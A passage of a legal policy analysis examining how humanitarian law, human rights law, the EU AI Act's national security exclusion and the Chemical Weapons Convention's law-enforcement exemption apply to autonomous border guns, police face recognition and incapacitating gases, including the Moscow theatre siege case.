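| What must the shooter do first? | Take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians | Warn, allow time to comply and use less harmful means where possible |

The police test requires a separate justification for each person shot at. The wartime test lets a commander decide on an attack against many people at once, so it is much easier to satisfy with a machine.

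### One border gun in war and in peace

In the 2000s the South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea that combined cameras, heat sensors, a loudspeaker and a machine gun. The company said a person had to approve each shot, though some reports described an automatic mode. Suppose a state installs a similar gun on its border and lets it shoot, without human approval, anyone who crosses a marked line at night and ignores a recorded order to stop.

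If an enemy army is attacking across that border, the main difficulty is distinguishing soldiers from civilians, since refugees may cross too. A commander could still use the gun lawfully by controlling its surroundings, for example by evacuating and fencing the strip and switching the gun on only during an assault. Most of the legal judgment would then come before the gun fired. The ICRC told the expert group in September that existing law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The gun would also have to hold fire when a soldier surrendered or lay wounded. Proportionality would be easy to satisfy in an empty strip but much harder beside a village.

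In peacetime the person crossing is more likely to be a smuggler or a migrant. Entering a country illegally does not threaten anyone's life, so lethal force is unnecessary and the gun fails the first legal test. Better sensors would not solve this, because killing a correctly identified smuggler would still be unlawful.

The case for firing is only slightly stronger if the smuggler is carrying a rifle. A border guard may shoot in self-defence, but an unattended gun has no guard beside it at risk, so it could fire only to protect somebody else from imminent danger. Its owner would also have to show that a barrier, a patrol or a less harmful weapon could not have removed that danger. The recorded warning would count only if the person could hear it, understand it and have time to obey.

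Human Rights Watch reaches the same result but relies more on what machines cannot do. Its 2025 report argues that autonomous weapons would miss subtle cues in behaviour and could not calm a confrontation by talking. It adds that people facing a machine might panic, and the machine might mistake their fear for a threat. Unlike the objection about the unattended gun, this part of the argument could weaken as the technology improves, which the report partly concedes by limiting one of its claims to "at least at this point".

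The report also finds conflicts with five other rights and principles. Sending autonomous weapons to police a protest could deter people from attending, which would undermine the right to peaceful assembly. Biased training data could lead to discrimination, and building the systems would probably require mass surveillance, in breach of the right to privacy. Killing people on the basis of data points would violate human dignity, however accurate the system. Victims might have no effective remedy if nobody could explain why the machine fired. The dignity argument would rule out these weapons in war as well as in peace, but states that use them are the least likely to accept it.

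A court has already considered a weapon similar to this gun. From the early 1970s until 1984, East Germany fitted its border fence with tripwire devices that fired metal fragments at people trying to escape. After reunification, German courts convicted senior East German officials over deaths at the border. The officials complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had punished them for acts that were lawful at the time. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the court rejected the complaint. It found that mines and automatic-fire systems, because of their automatic and indiscriminate effect, flagrantly violated rights in East Germany's own constitution. That law already existed when East Germany installed the devices, but no independent court applied it to them until after the state had ceased to exist.

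#### Below the threshold of war

Many confrontations are harder to classify than an invasion or a smuggling run. International courts generally treat violence between a state and an armed group as an armed conflict only if the fighting is sustained and the group is organised. Two smugglers who shoot at a patrol do not meet that standard, but a militia that raids the border every week might. The government that owns the gun classifies the situation first, and it has an interest in choosing the looser test for using force.

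In October 2025, after US forces had killed people on boats that the United States accused of carrying drugs, the Trump administration notified Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, rejected that position and said the strikes violated human rights law. The strikes were not autonomous, but a government could use the same classification to justify using a machine that targets boats by their profile.

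### How far human rights law follows a state into battle

The standard answer comes from the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court held that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global human rights treaty, continues to apply in war, except for rights that a state may suspend in an emergency. States may never suspend the right to life. The Court rejected some states' argument that the Covenant protected people only in peacetime.

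They then limited the practical effect of that finding by holding that, in combat, humanitarian law determines which killings are "arbitrary" and therefore forbidden by the Covenant. Lawyers call this *lex specialis*, meaning that the more specific law decides the question. If the border gun kills an attacking soldier lawfully under humanitarian law, the killing normally does not violate human rights law either.

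The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, goes further in its General Comment 36. It accepts that killings consistent with humanitarian law are generally not arbitrary, but it wants states to establish that an autonomous weapon's use conforms with the right to life before they put it into operation, in war or in peace. The Committee also says that a state's duties extend to people abroad whose lives its military activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. Under that view, a state could not avoid the Covenant because the weapon or its victims were outside its territory. States give weight to the Committee's interpretations, but these are not binding, and the United States has long denied that the Covenant applies outside its own territory.

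#### The 2021 ruling on Georgia

The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding rulings against states, but only to protect people within their "jurisdiction". People on a state's own territory normally qualify. For people elsewhere, the Court has asked whether the state controlled the area or had authority over the individual.

*Georgia v. Russia (II)* concerned the war of August 2008. In January 2021, the Court held by eleven votes to six that people affected by the fighting between 8 and 12 August were not within Russia's jurisdiction. It reasoned that neither form of control existed while two armies were struggling for territory in a "context of chaos". It therefore could not decide whether Russian bombing and shelling in those five days had violated the right to life.

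The ruling still held Russia responsible for its conduct after the ceasefire in the areas it controlled, and for its treatment of the civilians and soldiers it detained. Russia also had to investigate deaths from the active fighting, even though the Court could not judge the attacks that caused them. Humanitarian law applied throughout, but it gives bereaved families no international court where they can sue a state.

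The judges also distinguished the battle from isolated acts at close range. In *Andreou v. Turkey* (2009), the Court had held Turkey responsible when its forces in Cyprus fired on a crowd and wounded a woman who stood outside the territory they controlled. A border gun that shot somebody just across the line in peacetime would resemble that case. It is less clear whether an autonomous drone attack a hundred kilometres away would be close enough.

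#### The 2025 ruling on Ukraine

In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, decided on 9 July 2025, the Court held that Russia's jurisdiction did extend to people affected by its military attacks in Ukraine, including in places it did not control. The judges found that Russia's years of extensive, carefully planned attacks to take control of Ukrainian territory were incompatible with any idea of chaos. They held Russia responsible for unlawful attacks on civilians and for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014, which killed 298 people.

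The change matters greatly to anyone caught in a planned invasion by a state in the European human rights system, because active fighting no longer automatically puts battlefield deaths outside the Court's jurisdiction. The same would probably apply to an attacker that used autonomous weapons in such a campaign, since choosing targets by software does not make the campaign any less planned.

The judges did not formally overturn the Georgian ruling, however. They relied on the scale, duration and purpose of Russia's attacks, so it is uncertain how they would treat a five-day war or a single cross-border strike. Their decision covers events only up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention, and it binds no state outside the Convention system, such as the United States, China or Israel. Even within that system, the judges read the right to life together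 with humanitarian law, so victims can bring claims to the court, but the test for policing does not replace the test for war.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's 128 parties ended their Review Conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, the legal news service JURIST reported. They instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Only afterwards will they decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

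Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already governs the weapons. Türkiye had objected in September, saying that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument and that its references to human control set no standard beyond existing law.

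Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Two weeks later, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Law enforcement is not in the mandate as JURIST describes it, and the dispute in Geneva was about the battlefield. The elements the experts agreed in September also concern armed conflict, and they are the obvious basis for the experts' next draft. The experts could still propose a wider scope under the 2001 amendment. But if several states would not accept a general reference to other bodies of law in a non-binding report, they are unlikely to accept police duties in a treaty.

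Human Rights Watch wants negotiations in a forum that decides by vote, where a few states could not block a wider scope. Russia told the preparatory meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. A majority could adopt a treaty that covers police as well as soldiers, but it could not make the major military powers join.

### Directive 3000.09

A state can make its own rules without waiting for a treaty. The best-known example is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such systems before formal development begins and again before forces receive them. Some types are exempt from review, such as supervised defences that intercept incoming missiles.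 The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when military need is urgent.

The directive requires specific officials to review a weapon before anyone uses it and sets standards for testing it, which general law mostly does not do. But it is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without new legislation, and a person injured by a weapon cannot sue merely because officials skipped a review. Congress has so far asked for information instead of writing the rules into statute. It first required the department to report changes to the directive, and since fiscal year 2026 the department must also notify Congress of waivers. This makes a waiver harder to hide but does not let lawmakers block it.

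The directive also binds only one department. It would apply if the US Army placed the sentry gun on the Mexican border, but not if Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, bought the same gun. It does not cover the FBI or city police either. These agencies would answer to constitutional law. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect who poses no significant threat of death or serious injury. That rule would forbid most of what the gun is programmed to do, but it would not require the agency to test the gun or have a senior official approve it.

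Police have shown interest in armed robots, although the known cases involve remote control, not autonomy. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives attached to a robot. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed themselves a week later after public protest. They had no international or federal rule on police robots to guide them.

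### How well general law fills the space

For police killings in peacetime, the defenders of general law have a strong case. Human rights law forbids the border gun from shooting a smuggler more clearly than the CCW drafts do. Extending those drafts to the police unchanged could reduce protection, because their central requirement is compliance with humanitarian law, which is looser than human rights law. A single treaty for war and policing would have to keep the stricter human rights test for police.

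Human rights law fills the gap less well before anyone has died. States that joined Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, but that duty covers only means of warfare. The provisions on testing, operator training and legal review in the experts' text also apply only to weapons in armed conflict. General Comment 36 comes closest to a comparable duty for police weapons, but states can decline to follow it. Courts usually rule on a shooting years later, using the evidence that the agency kept.

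Human Rights Watch expects the law to struggle even then, because prosecutors may be unable to prove that an operator intended or foresaw what an opaque system did. This problem is serious for criminal trials but smaller for claims against the state. A government that installs a gun on its border is responsible for the people it kills, and human rights courts do not need to identify a guilty operator to hold the state responsible. They do need jurisdiction and a government that obeys their judgments. Russia had already left the European system when the Court ruled against it in 2025.

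In war, general law already applies to autonomous weapons, mostly through humanitarian law, so Russia and Türkiye are right that the weapons are not in a legal vacuum. They disagree with the states seeking a treaty about whether the existing rules are specific enough. The ICRC said in September that limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration follow from duties that armies already have, but that states need to spell them out as requirements. Police forces need equally detailed rules on testing and supervision, and the next two years of drafting in Geneva are unlikely to provide them.

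## Does other law apply where the EU AI Act excludes national security?

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons deal with armies and not the police, whereas the EU's AI Act covers the police but excludes military, defence and national security uses. The Act's drafters justified this exclusion by pointing to other law. Following a single product from one customer to the next is a good way to check how far that law regulates the excluded uses.

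### What the exclusion covers

The Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quotes that text and proposes an amendment to clarify it. Article 2(3) of the final *EU AI Act* (2024) instead broadens the exclusion to defence and national security. It applies "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved.

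The word "exclusively" keeps mixed products inside the Act, so a company that sells one system to both an army and a police force must make the system comply with it. The phrase "where and in so far" applies the test to each sale and each use, so a single product can be outside the Act for one customer and inside it for another.

The exclusion depends on the purpose for which AI is used, whatever type of entity uses it. An intelligence agency comes under the Act when it uses AI for something other than national security. A private company can be outside the Act while it does national security work for that agency, whereas an exclusion limited to public bodies would have kept contractors under the Act.

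Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a military or national security system enters the Act's scope if anyone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily, and whoever uses it that way must make it comply. Conversely, a civilian system leaves the scope when an army or intelligence service uses it for excluded purposes. The user doesn't have to report the change in either direction, so an agency that misclassifies its own use may go unnoticed.

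### One system, four users

Suppose a European company builds software that compares faces in live camera footage with a watchlist. The Act calls this real-time remote biometric identification because it identifies people at a distance without their taking part.

#### An army

The company sells the software to an army, which uses it to spot known fighters approaching a base abroad. Neither has any duty under the Act, so the company doesn't have to assess the system's accuracy or document how it works, and the army doesn't have to assign a trained person to oversee it. The Act's bans don't apply either, including those on scraping the internet to build face databases and on using biometric data to infer someone's race or religion. Humanitarian law governs any attack that relies on a match.

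The company keeps this freedom only as long as it sells for excluded purposes. Under the Act, a system's purpose depends partly on its sales material. If the company's brochure also offered the software to police, the company would be responsible for a mixed-purpose product and would have to meet the Act's requirements, though the army could go on using the software as before.

#### An intelligence agency

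The country's domestic intelligence service then installs the software at a railway station to follow suspected foreign agents. The use is still excluded, now because its purpose is national security rather than military. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) gives almost this example and extends it to a private operator that an intelligence agency hires for the task. The Act does not require the agency or the operator to get a judge's approval, register the system or carry out an impact assessment. Any warrant requirement would come from national law.

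The agency could also send its footage to a supplier outside the EU and use only the results. Article 2(3) also excludes this from the Act, provided the agency uses the results exclusively for national security. The Commission, however, treats the activities of the EU's own police agency, Europol, and border agency, Frontex, as covered by the Act.

#### Police at a football match

Police borrow the system for a European Championship match. The change-of-use rule applies even if they return it that evening, so the police must make sure the system complies with the Act.

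The EU AI Act bans live face searches by law enforcement in places open to the public. The Commission discusses a police van that scans faces outside a stadium hosting a match. The van's watchlist includes suspects in crimes from the most serious down to burglary, people of interest to intelligence services, and vulnerable people with mental illnesses. The police have no information that any particular person will attend. The Commission considers this illegal because the list is too unspecific and has no link to the match.

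To be lawful, a search would have to aim to find victims of certain crimes or missing persons, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate a suspect in a listed serious crime. National law would also have to permit it. The police would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they could start the search and request approval within 24 hours, but they would have to stop and delete everything if approval was refused. They would also have to report each use to the regulators for AI products and data protection.

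The police may struggle to get the technical information they need. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes "high-risk", the Act's category for sensitive uses such as biometric identification, takes over the maker's duties, and the original maker must help them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known failures and access for testing. But a maker can avoid the duty to help by stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It is also doubtful that the duty binds a company whose only sale was outside the Act.

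#### A private security firm

The stadium's owner hires a security firm to run the same software and keep out fans the club has banned. The ban on police use doesn't apply because the firm is not doing law enforcement. The software is still high-risk. Once the relevant duties start, the seller must have it assessed and registered, and the firm must follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers and keep its logs for at least six months. The firm will usually not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, a duty that mainly binds public bodies and companies providing public services.

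Data protection law is stricter on private and school use of live face recognition. The Commission lists several cases in which courts or regulators stopped such use. A French court rejected a trial at two schools because badges would have served the same purpose with less intrusion. The Dutch data protection authority acted against a supermarket that wanted to use face recognition to catch shoplifters, and French and Spanish authorities opposed its use at football grounds.

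The firm's legal position depends on its client, even if the cameras and software are the same. The Commission writes that a shopping mall may search for shoplifters on its own behalf without breaking the AI Act's ban, but not if the police have entrusted it with the task. If an intelligence agency gave the firm a national security task, the Act would not apply at all.

### Narrower openings for police and border authorities

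The Act doesn't apply to a foreign police force or international organisation that uses AI while cooperating with an EU country on law enforcement, provided the cooperation agreement adequately protects fundamental rights. The EU country's regulator judges whether it does. The exemption can also cover private companies that work for the foreign authority. The Commission notes that European police who receive the results remain responsible for using them lawfully. If a foreign partner identifies someone from a photograph from the stadium, EU law still applies to an arrest based on that match, even though the Act doesn't cover the partner's software.

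The ban on live searches covers only use, so the company may still sell the software. The police may install cameras capable of face recognition as long as they don't use them for a prohibited search. Ireland and Denmark, which have special arrangements under the EU treaties, may choose not to apply the ban to their police.

The largest of these gaps is that the ban no longer applies if police record the crowd and search the footage afterwards. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. For a targeted search for a suspect, they must ask a judge or a similar authority for approval within 48 hours. They don't need approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time from verifiable facts linked to the offence. The Act still forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

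Police may also put a high-risk system into service before anyone has formally assessed it, if public security urgently requires it and they request permission without undue delay. Most high-risk systems go into a public EU database, but those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that contains less information and that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, so an asylum seeker's lawyer cannot use the database to find out which software an authority has bought.

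### The 2026 amendments

For police and intelligence services, the omnibus mainly affects timing. It left the national security exclusion, the exclusion for foreign authorities and the rule on the closed register unchanged, but deleted one of the entries that providers had to file in that register for systems they considered not to be high-risk. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

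| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on live face searches by police |
| 2 August 2025 | Fines for breaking the bans, and the duty on states to appoint regulators |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on sellers and users of high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics and policing |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities, even if nobody has redesigned them |

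The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They also postponed the rule on judicial approval for searching recorded footage, although the Commission's 2025 guidelines still give the old date.

A police force that buys an existing product in November 2027 can therefore use it until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties, if nobody significantly changes its design. The grace period covers a whole model, so it also applies to later copies. It doesn't weaken the ban on live searches, and police who want to use an exception to that ban must meet its conditions now, including the impact assessment.

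At present, the national security exclusion mainly frees an agency from the bans. From December 2027 it will also free the agency from testing, oversight and record-keeping duties, so governments will have more to gain from using the exclusion.

### The EU court rulings of 2020

On 6 October 2020 the EU Court of Justice decided two cases about surveillance for national security. In *Privacy International*, a British campaign group challenged a law that let ministers order telecoms companies to pass bulk data about communications to the intelligence agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a French digital rights group and others challenged rules that made companies store such data. Governments argued that EU law didn't apply, because the treaties leave national security to the member states.

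In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court accepted that each state defines its own security interests, but held that a security purpose alone cannot "render EU law inapplicable". Vogiatzoglou explains that the exclusion applies to what a state does by itself. When a state makes private companies store or hand over data, EU law still governs their work, and the Court can review the measure. The Court still allowed general data storage for a limited time, under independent review, when a state faces a serious threat to national security that is real and present or foreseeable.

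The Court also defined national security as covering the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including the prevention of activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. An ordinary risk of disorder or serious crime does not qualify. In later cases the Court held that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside the definition.

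Vogiatzoglou writes that the Act's exclusion of private contractors arguably contradicts these rulings, and that the rulings prevail because the Court was interpreting the treaties, which rank above the Act. The Commission's guidelines quote *Privacy International* but, a few paragraphs later, place a private operator working for an intelligence agency outside the Act.

A good reply to Vogiatzoglou is that the 2020 cases concerned a privacy directive that already regulated telecoms companies, and the Court refused to let governments take those companies out of it. The AI Act never covered contractors who do national security work, and EU legislators may choose to leave a subject unregulated. The rulings give stronger support to a narrow reading of "national security", which would stop governments from using the label for ordinary policing. They also matter for data protection law, which regulates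 the companies involved.

### How much other law remains

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its separate data protection directive for police both exclude national security activities. Vogiatzoglou argues that the 2020 rulings limit these exclusions too, so that data protection law applies if a company or a police force first collected the data. On this reading, data protection law would apply if the intelligence agency at the railway station took footage from the station's operator. If the agency used its own cameras, software and staff, only national law and human rights law would apply.

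Where data protection law applies, it heavily restricts face recognition. Police may process biometric data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards, and companies need explicit consent or a specific legal ground. But these laws bind whoever handles the data, so they don't require the maker to have the software assessed before selling it. They also contain no equivalent of the Act's ban on live searches. The GDPR may also change, as amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

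National intelligence law varies most between member states. Recital 24 relies on "specific national rules" for security work but names none. Such rules can be demanding, as in Germany, where the Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the foreign intelligence service must respect fundamental rights even when it monitors foreigners abroad. Parliament then created an independent council to check the legality of such monitoring. The AI Act does not require other member states to do the same.

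The European Convention on Human Rights also limits what intelligence services may do. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found that Britain's system lacked adequate safeguards, including independent approval at the outset. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Court found that Moscow police had acted disproportionately in using face recognition to identify and arrest a man who staged a peaceful solo protest on the metro. It reasoned that the protest had endangered neither public order nor transport safety.

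The Commission bases one of its examples on that case. Police search recorded footage to identify the organiser of a protest held without notifying the city authorities, which is a minor offence in the example. The AI Act doesn't prohibit the search, but the Commission, citing *Glukhin*, doubts that it would be strictly necessary under data protection law.

General law thus limits whom a state may watch fairly well, especially when a company is involved or a victim finds out. As with police weapons, however, it does not require the agency to test the system before using it. The AI Act would require such testing from December 2027 if the use were not excluded.

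### The critics' case and the legislators' reply

ECNL, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised the final exclusion. Vogiatzoglou reports that they share the Slovenian campaigners' fear that governments will misuse the national security label, for example in border control. *Cop out*, a report on security exemptions in the Act by the civil liberties group Statewatch, adds that AI could become highly invasive in those fields. Its examples include software that looks for "irregular travelling patterns", monitors how well individual migrants integrate, or assigns asylum seekers to detention centres.

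The overlap between national and public security makes the fear plausible. EU law defines both as involving serious threats to society's fundamental interests, and terrorism falls under both. The Act lets police seek permission for a live face search when a terrorist attack is foreseeable, while the Court gives terrorism as its example of a national security threat. A government that expects an attack on the stadium could send the police, who need an independent authority's approval, or the intelligence service, which needs none under the Act. Vogiatzoglou adds that the Court's distinction depends on how serious and immediate a threat is, which a company cannot know when it puts a product on the market.

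In reply to critics, the legislators cite the treaty's division of powers and the operational needs of security work. The change-of-use rule also addresses part of the criticism, because it brings a military system under the Act once police use it for their own work. The Commission adds that the Act always covers AI used to prevent or investigate crime.

The treaty argument is the stronger of the two. Operational needs would justify secrecy, but the police also need secrecy, and the Act gives them a non-public register and lets them withhold sensitive operational data. Legislators could have treated intelligence services the same way. The decision to exclude those services entirely has more to do with who has the power to regulate them than with operational needs.

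### Evidence of use, and what would settle the exclusion's width

The critics describe a risk but cite no documented case of a government using the exclusion to avoid the Act. Statewatch wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, authorities were not yet using AI for the purposes it listed. Vogiatzoglou's main precedent, the Pegasus affair, concerned spyware and began before the Act existed.

This is weak evidence that governments will not use the exclusion. The high-risk duties have not started, so governments have had little to avoid except the bans. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026), a review by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. An intelligence service would also rarely disclose its use of face recognition or its legal reasons for using it.

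A ruling from the EU Court of Justice would settle most of the uncertainty. The Commission says the bans have direct effect, so a person whose face the police scanned at the stadium could sue in a national court and ask for an immediate order to stop. If the government claimed national security, the national court could refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. That court would have to decide whether the definition from *La Quadrature du Net* governs the Act, how closely a court may examine a government's claim, and whether a private contractor can share the exclusion. The claimant would first have to learn of the scan, which is more likely with a police van than with an intelligence agency's cameras.

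Commission guidance could help sooner. It could state which facts distinguish a national security operation from counter-terrorism policing, and require an agency to record its reasons before it starts. The Commission has promised to revise its guidelines on the bans in light of experience and new rulings. According to a law firm briefing, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), it also issued draft guidelines on high-risk systems in summer 2026. The final version could include these criteria. But the guidelines are not binding, and a government could keep to a wider reading of the exclusion until the Court ruled otherwise.

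## Do governments use the gap? Chemical agents banned in war and allowed to police

Nobody has yet documented a government using the AI Act's national security exclusion to escape the Act, but that exclusion has applied for less than two years. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a longer record. In force since 1997, it lets police use some toxic chemicals that it bans in war. In 2002 Russian security forces ended a hostage crisis with a secret gas, and more than 120 hostages died. The treaty's members did not declare that kind of police weapon unlawful until 2021, and Russia still rejects the decision.

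### How the Convention defines a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all toxic chemicals except those held for named permitted purposes, so a chemist can't escape the ban by making a new one. AI rules could also use this drafting method, called a general-purpose criterion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose.

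Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. The Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, but these mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check, so an unlisted chemical can still be a weapon.

The Convention permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons
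- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity
- "law enforcement including domestic riot control"

The limit on types and quantities means that a government cannot rely on a declared purpose alone, because inspectors can check munitions more easily than intent. *Perilous Paths* (Crowley, 2016) describes a case in which the limit worked. In 2010 researchers found a Turkish state-owned manufacturer promoting a tear gas mortar round at an arms fair in Cape Town. The round could travel more than eight kilometres, much farther than police need to disperse a crowd. Turkey's ambassador to the OPCW confirmed in February 2011 that the Convention prohibited such ammunition, and Turkey reported destroying the remaining rounds.

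The Convention classes tear gas and similar irritants as riot control agents, which it defines as chemicals not listed in its schedules whose irritating or disabling effects start quickly and disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use them, but Article I forbids their use "as a method of warfare".

The treaty therefore clearly bans toxic chemicals as weapons in armed conflict and allows tear gas in policing. It is much less clear whether police may use anything stronger. The treaty defines neither "law enforcement" nor "method of warfare".

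### Why negotiators accepted an opening for police

States had good reasons to keep tear gas off the battlefield. Soldiers under gas attack cannot tell at once whether the gas is lethal, so they may respond with something worse. In the First World War, armies used irritants before Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915. Tear gas can also make other weapons deadlier. US forces in Vietnam used it to drive fighters out of bunkers and tunnels.

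But police in most countries used tear gas against crowds, and few governments would have given it up. Even Crowley, who criticizes how police use tear gas, accepts that it can be an important alternative to firearms.

The United States also wanted to keep some military uses. A 1975 presidential order had renounced the first use of riot control agents in war, except in defensive operations to save lives, such as rescuing downed pilots or controlling rioting prisoners. Many other governments wanted a complete ban in war. The negotiators compromised by giving riot control agents a separate ban and leaving "method of warfare" undefined, so each government could keep its own reading. A late draft by the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that drafted the treaty, already contained the ban's final wording. The Conference worked by consensus, so any member could have blocked a stricter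 text.

The reason the treaty permits "law enforcement" in general, and not only riot control, is less obvious. Lawyers often mention executions by lethal injection, which some US states used and which rely on toxic drugs. A treaty that permitted only riot control would have made these executions legally doubtful.

The compromise on tear gas mattered for American ratification. The Senate approved the Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, on the condition that the president not alter the 1975 order. Approval needed 67 votes, so losing eight supporters would have kept out the United States, which had one of the world's two largest chemical arsenals.

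### The Moscow theatre siege

On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 Chechen separatists took more than 900 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre during a musical. They rigged the building with explosives, placed 18 suicide bombers among the audience, and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya.

Early on 26 October, security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium through the ventilation system. Once the bombers began to lose consciousness, a special squad stormed the building. It shot most of the bombers while they were unconscious and killed the others in the gunfire that followed. No bomb exploded, and more than 730 hostages survived. By the end of the year, investigators had counted 129 dead hostages, three of whom had died from gunshots.

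Russia has never published the gas's formula. Official experts found no "direct causal link" between the gas and the deaths, which they attributed to a combination of factors including stress, dehydration and existing illness. A few days after the siege, Russia's health minister denied that the operation had used any substance covered by the Convention.

The siege is weak evidence that the law enforcement exemption caused the use of gas. The planners had hundreds of hostages to save and only about two days to prepare, and they would probably have used gas under a stricter treaty too. The exemption mattered more afterwards. Because its wording is general, Russia could present the operation as lawful policing, and other governments could not point to a clear breach.

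### What the European Court found lawful and unlawful

Sixty-four survivors and bereaved relatives took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the judges first rejected the official account of the deaths, calling it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died almost simultaneously of earlier health problems. They concluded that the gas was a primary cause of many of the deaths.

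The judges then gave the authorities considerable latitude on the storming, because the crisis was exceptional, time was short and the hostage-takers controlled the building. They examined the rescue more strictly, because the authorities had had about two days to prepare it and controlled the area outside.

The judges found that neither the decision to storm the theatre nor the use of the gas violated the right to life. The gas was dangerous and potentially lethal, but the authorities did not intend it to kill. It reduced the risk of an explosion and left the hostages a high chance of survival, provided that the rescue was efficient. Russian law did not specify which weapons the security forces could use, and the judges accepted that the gas was probably an improvised solution outside any police manual. In a routine police operation, such vague law could itself have been a violation, but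 the judges excused it because the crisis was so large and unpredictable.

The rescue did violate the right to life. The authorities had prepared for gunshot and blast wounds, so most of the extra staff they sent to hospitals were surgeons, but the victims needed specialists in poisoning. Most medics learned about the gas only from colleagues at the scene or from the victims' symptoms. Mass evacuation began at least 80 minutes after the gas entered the hall. Rescuers laid many unconscious people on their backs, which put them at risk of choking. One hospital received 213 victims within half an hour, while the hospital nearest the theatre admitted far fewer than planned. About 60 of the dead showed no sign of medical treatment when they reached hospital.

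Russia also violated its duty to investigate. Prosecutors opened a case on terrorism and hostage-taking, which did not cover official negligence. The investigating team included officers of the FSB, the security service that had run the operation, but they did not obtain the formula from their own agency. Officials destroyed all the working papers of the crisis headquarters.

Human rights law applied to the siege, and the victims won a judgment and compensation, but only after nine years. It limited the choice of weapon much less firmly. The judges assessed the gas under the right to life and did not apply the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without the gas's formula, they could not have checked whether its type and quantity suited law enforcement. They also declined to assess the dose. The applicants were hostages and hostages' relatives, so the Court did not rule on whether the squad could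 lawfully shoot unconscious bombers.

Another government could read the judgment as allowing such a gas if it sent enough doctors. But the applicants said that when Peru considered a similar gas during a hostage crisis in 1997, American officials advised that 400 hostages would need 1,000 doctors on hand at once. Peru decided against using the gas.

### Two readings of "law enforcement"

The siege left governments with the question of which chemicals the law allows police to use. The ICRC's *Incapacitating Chemical Agents* (2013), the report of an expert meeting in Montreux, describes two interpretations. Some experts held that police may use only riot control agents, while others thought that stronger chemicals might be permissible too.

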